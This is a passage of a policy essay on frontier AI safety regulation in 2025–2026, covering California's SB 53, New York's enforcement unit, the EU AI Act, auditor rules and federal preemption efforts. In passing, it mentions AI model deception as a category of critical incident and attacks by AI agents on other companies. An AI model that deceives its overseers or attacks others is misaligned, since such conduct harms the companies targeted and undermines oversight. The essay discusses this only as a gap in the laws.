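New York's attorney general also announced a team to enforce the state's law, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, on November 17, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit will also give technical help to other investigations, and the attorney general's office has encouraged AI employees to report wrongdoing. The law firm thinks that New York, California and Illinois have together created "a de facto national standard" for how the most advanced developers report on safety and incidents.

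The Illinois audit could make the biggest difference, because California's SB 53 relies mostly on companies' own accounts of their compliance. An earlier version of SB 53, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would also have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially followed its safety plans and sent a summary to the attorney general. Legislators removed the audit requirement in response to the bill's opponents, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

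California's 2026 laws regulate the auditors instead. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that an auditor may not assess its own earlier work or have an interest that would impair its objectivity. It also may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. These rules should help against the worst conflicts of interest, but they presumably still allow the client to pay the auditor an ordinary fee, and the Gujarat factories showed how much damage such fees can do.

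Neither California law requires developers to be audited, although an audit may reduce a developer's liability if its AI causes harm. Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of placing credentialed auditors inside frontier companies. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that in November the state published recommendations for more legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

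### What companies published before and after the laws

SB 53 does not appear to have produced many new safety frameworks. By December 2025, a month before the law took effect, 12 of the 20 Seoul signers had published one, and the count was still 12 in mid-2026. Most American developers large enough to fall under the law had already published theirs. California's legislators acknowledged in the law's preamble that the major developers had made frameworks an industry practice, but said their reporting was not consistent or sufficient.

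The law matters more because it stops those companies from dropping or delaying their safety disclosures. Before 2026, a developer could delete its framework without breaking a legally enforceable promise. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its full safety report, and xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. Large developers must now publish a safety report by the day they release a model. OpenAI published its safety report with GPT-5.3-Codex, and the Midas Project based its complaint partly on that report.

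The law also requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. xAI and Google DeepMind did not explain several of the changes they made in 2025. In February 2026, after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and explained why. But Anthropic had also explained earlier revisions voluntarily, so this example is weak evidence of the law's effect. A better test will be whether companies that used to make changes without comment now give reasons, and whether those reasons contain anything an outsider can check.

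The EU's duty to publish training-data summaries began in August 2025, and a year later more than 30 companies had not published them. A few may not have been late, because the Act gives developers until August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duty began. Even so, the number suggests that an unenforced legal duty leaves plenty of room for free-riding. The replies to the August requests should show whether enforcement changes this.

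### Weaker promises when promises bind

SB 53 holds a company to whatever safety plan it has written, which gives the company a reason to promise less. Suppose developer A promises four weeks of external testing before every release, and developer B promises to consider external testing where appropriate. If both cut testing to one week, only A has broken the law. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, complained to Nolan about "how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company can choose its own plan and change it later.

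The incentive affects honest companies too. If a framework contains 20 specific promises and each has a 2 percent chance of an accidental breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is about 33 percent. With five promises, it is about 10 percent. A company's lawyers could therefore recommend cutting promises that its engineers intend to keep.

The evidence that AI companies have responded this way is mixed. Anthropic removed its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons. xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks in 2025 before the governor signed SB 53, though the legislature had been considering it since that January. The European platforms that dropped 31 percent of their measures before the disinformation code gained legal force are a clearer case, though politics may have played a part there too.

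A company's discretion is limited because it must cover all ten subjects and justify material changes, and because customers and journalists can compare the old version of its framework with the new one. But the law sets no minimum standard for any of the subjects. According to CalMatters, an earlier version of the bill required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The final version requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each subject, which a few general paragraphs might satisfy.

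The EU avoids part of this problem because it requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks regardless of what they have promised. A developer that removes a safeguard from its framework still has to show that it has dealt with the risk. However, a general duty is harder to apply than a specific promise. A court can fairly easily decide whether a company ran the four weeks of tests it had promised, but deciding whether its tests were adequate requires scientific judgment.

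A minimum standard combined with specific promises would be stronger than either alone. Most frontier developers operate in both the EU and the US, so they already face something like this combination, but it is split between two authorities that see different documents and apply different laws.

### Developers beyond the reach of the laws

SB 53 has two thresholds, and a company can stay below either. A developer with revenue of $400 million could train a model as powerful as any of its rivals' without needing a framework. It would still have to publish a basic report on the model and notify the state of critical incidents, but the law's civil penalty applies only to large developers. The law does not cover a company that trains a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

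The California State Assembly analysis records that legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the computing threshold, changes that favored the industry. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the law became weaker after lobbying by technology companies. Exempting small companies is reasonable, since a start-up with ten employees can't run a compliance department. An exemption is harder to justify for a company that can afford to train a frontier model, which may cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

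Foreign developers are a bigger difficulty. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the Chinese companies that have not signed the EU code. The AI Act still applies to them if they offer models in the EU. Таралеж's Bulgarian report *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки* says Virkkunen stated that some of the Commission's requests had gone to Chinese companies. The Commission could restrict a model's sale in Europe, but it can't easily recall weights that people have already downloaded, and it has little influence over a company that doesn't need European customers.

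Foreign companies that free-ride can undercut the firms that comply. If a Chinese developer skips expensive tests and sells a similar model for less, the complying firms will press their governments to relax the rules.

### Whether regulators can check

An authority also needs the staff and skill to detect violations. The AI Office has a panel of 60 independent experts to advise it and a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, etailment reports. Without them, it would depend heavily on what developers report. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked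 the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

Outsiders can help the AI Office only in limited ways. According to Help Net Security, the office's public complaint tool doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. But employees and contractors can report violations anonymously, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer. Employees are probably the most valuable source, since customers can rarely tell whether a developer skipped a safety test.

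California relies even more on information from inside companies. SB 53 creates no inspectorate and assigns no agency to test models. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports that the public can't read, and the attorney general has to build a case from documents, complaints and whistleblowers. From January 2027 the state must publish yearly reports on incidents and whistleblowers' complaints, but only as anonymized totals. Because the totals won't identify the company responsible for an incident, a careless developer's reputation may suffer no more than other developers'. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

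### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress can also override state laws, and courts can strike them down. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That autumn, supporters of a ban tried and failed to add one to a defense bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. Such an order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the administration has to rely on lawsuits, threats to withhold funding or a new act of Congress. The California Department of Justice counts three federal attempts to stop state regulation and has opposed them all.

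The three main state laws on frontier AI are similar, which weakens the best argument for overriding the states, that developers shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules for one model. SB 53 also lets California accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, so that a company following the federal standard counts as complying with the state's reporting rules. The more serious danger to safety is a federal law that replaces the state duties with voluntary promises alone. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* contrasts California's new laws with the White House meeting in September, where AI executives endorsed self-regulation.

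This became less likely in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centers, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general had already asked Congress to regulate large AI developers. But the president can veto a bill, and a compromise could still end the state laws in exchange for weak national rules. That possibility gives developers some reason to delay expensive compliance work that a federal law might make unnecessary.

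### The case against early rules

Critics of these laws argue that nobody yet knows which safety practices work, so a legislature that acts now may make the wrong ones mandatory. Google signed the EU code but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences, and xAI called much of it harmful to innovation. Companies may also spend their safety budgets on required documents instead of research that would reduce the danger. Once compliance departments and auditors have organized their work around a rule, they have an interest in keeping it.

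The first year gives critics two good examples of legislators misjudging where problems would start. The AI Act concentrates on models that companies put on the market, but the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing. California's definition of a critical incident requires death, enormous damage or a particular kind of deception, so it probably misses most attacks by AI agents on other companies.

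Those mistakes left dangerous conduct outside the law but did not force any company to follow a harmful practice. Legislators can correct them by widening a definition. SB 53 already covers risks from internal use, which suggests that its drafters had partly foreseen the problem.

The laws also leave companies a good deal of freedom. Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own methods but must review its framework at least once a year. The EU lets a company comply with the law without following the code. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the state's Department of Technology can recommend changes to the main definitions, but the legislature has to adopt them. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update some definitions directly, which would have been faster but given one official more power over who has to comply.

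This freedom is the best answer to the critics, but it also lets a company write a vague framework and then comply with it. Dates, definitions and duties to disclose are fairly safe to fix early, because they don't depend on knowing which safety method is best. Requiring a particular test for deception would be much riskier, since a better test might appear within months. Audits fall in between, because an auditor can already check whether a developer followed its framework, but judging whether the framework is good enough requires knowledge that auditors, and perhaps developers, don't yet have.
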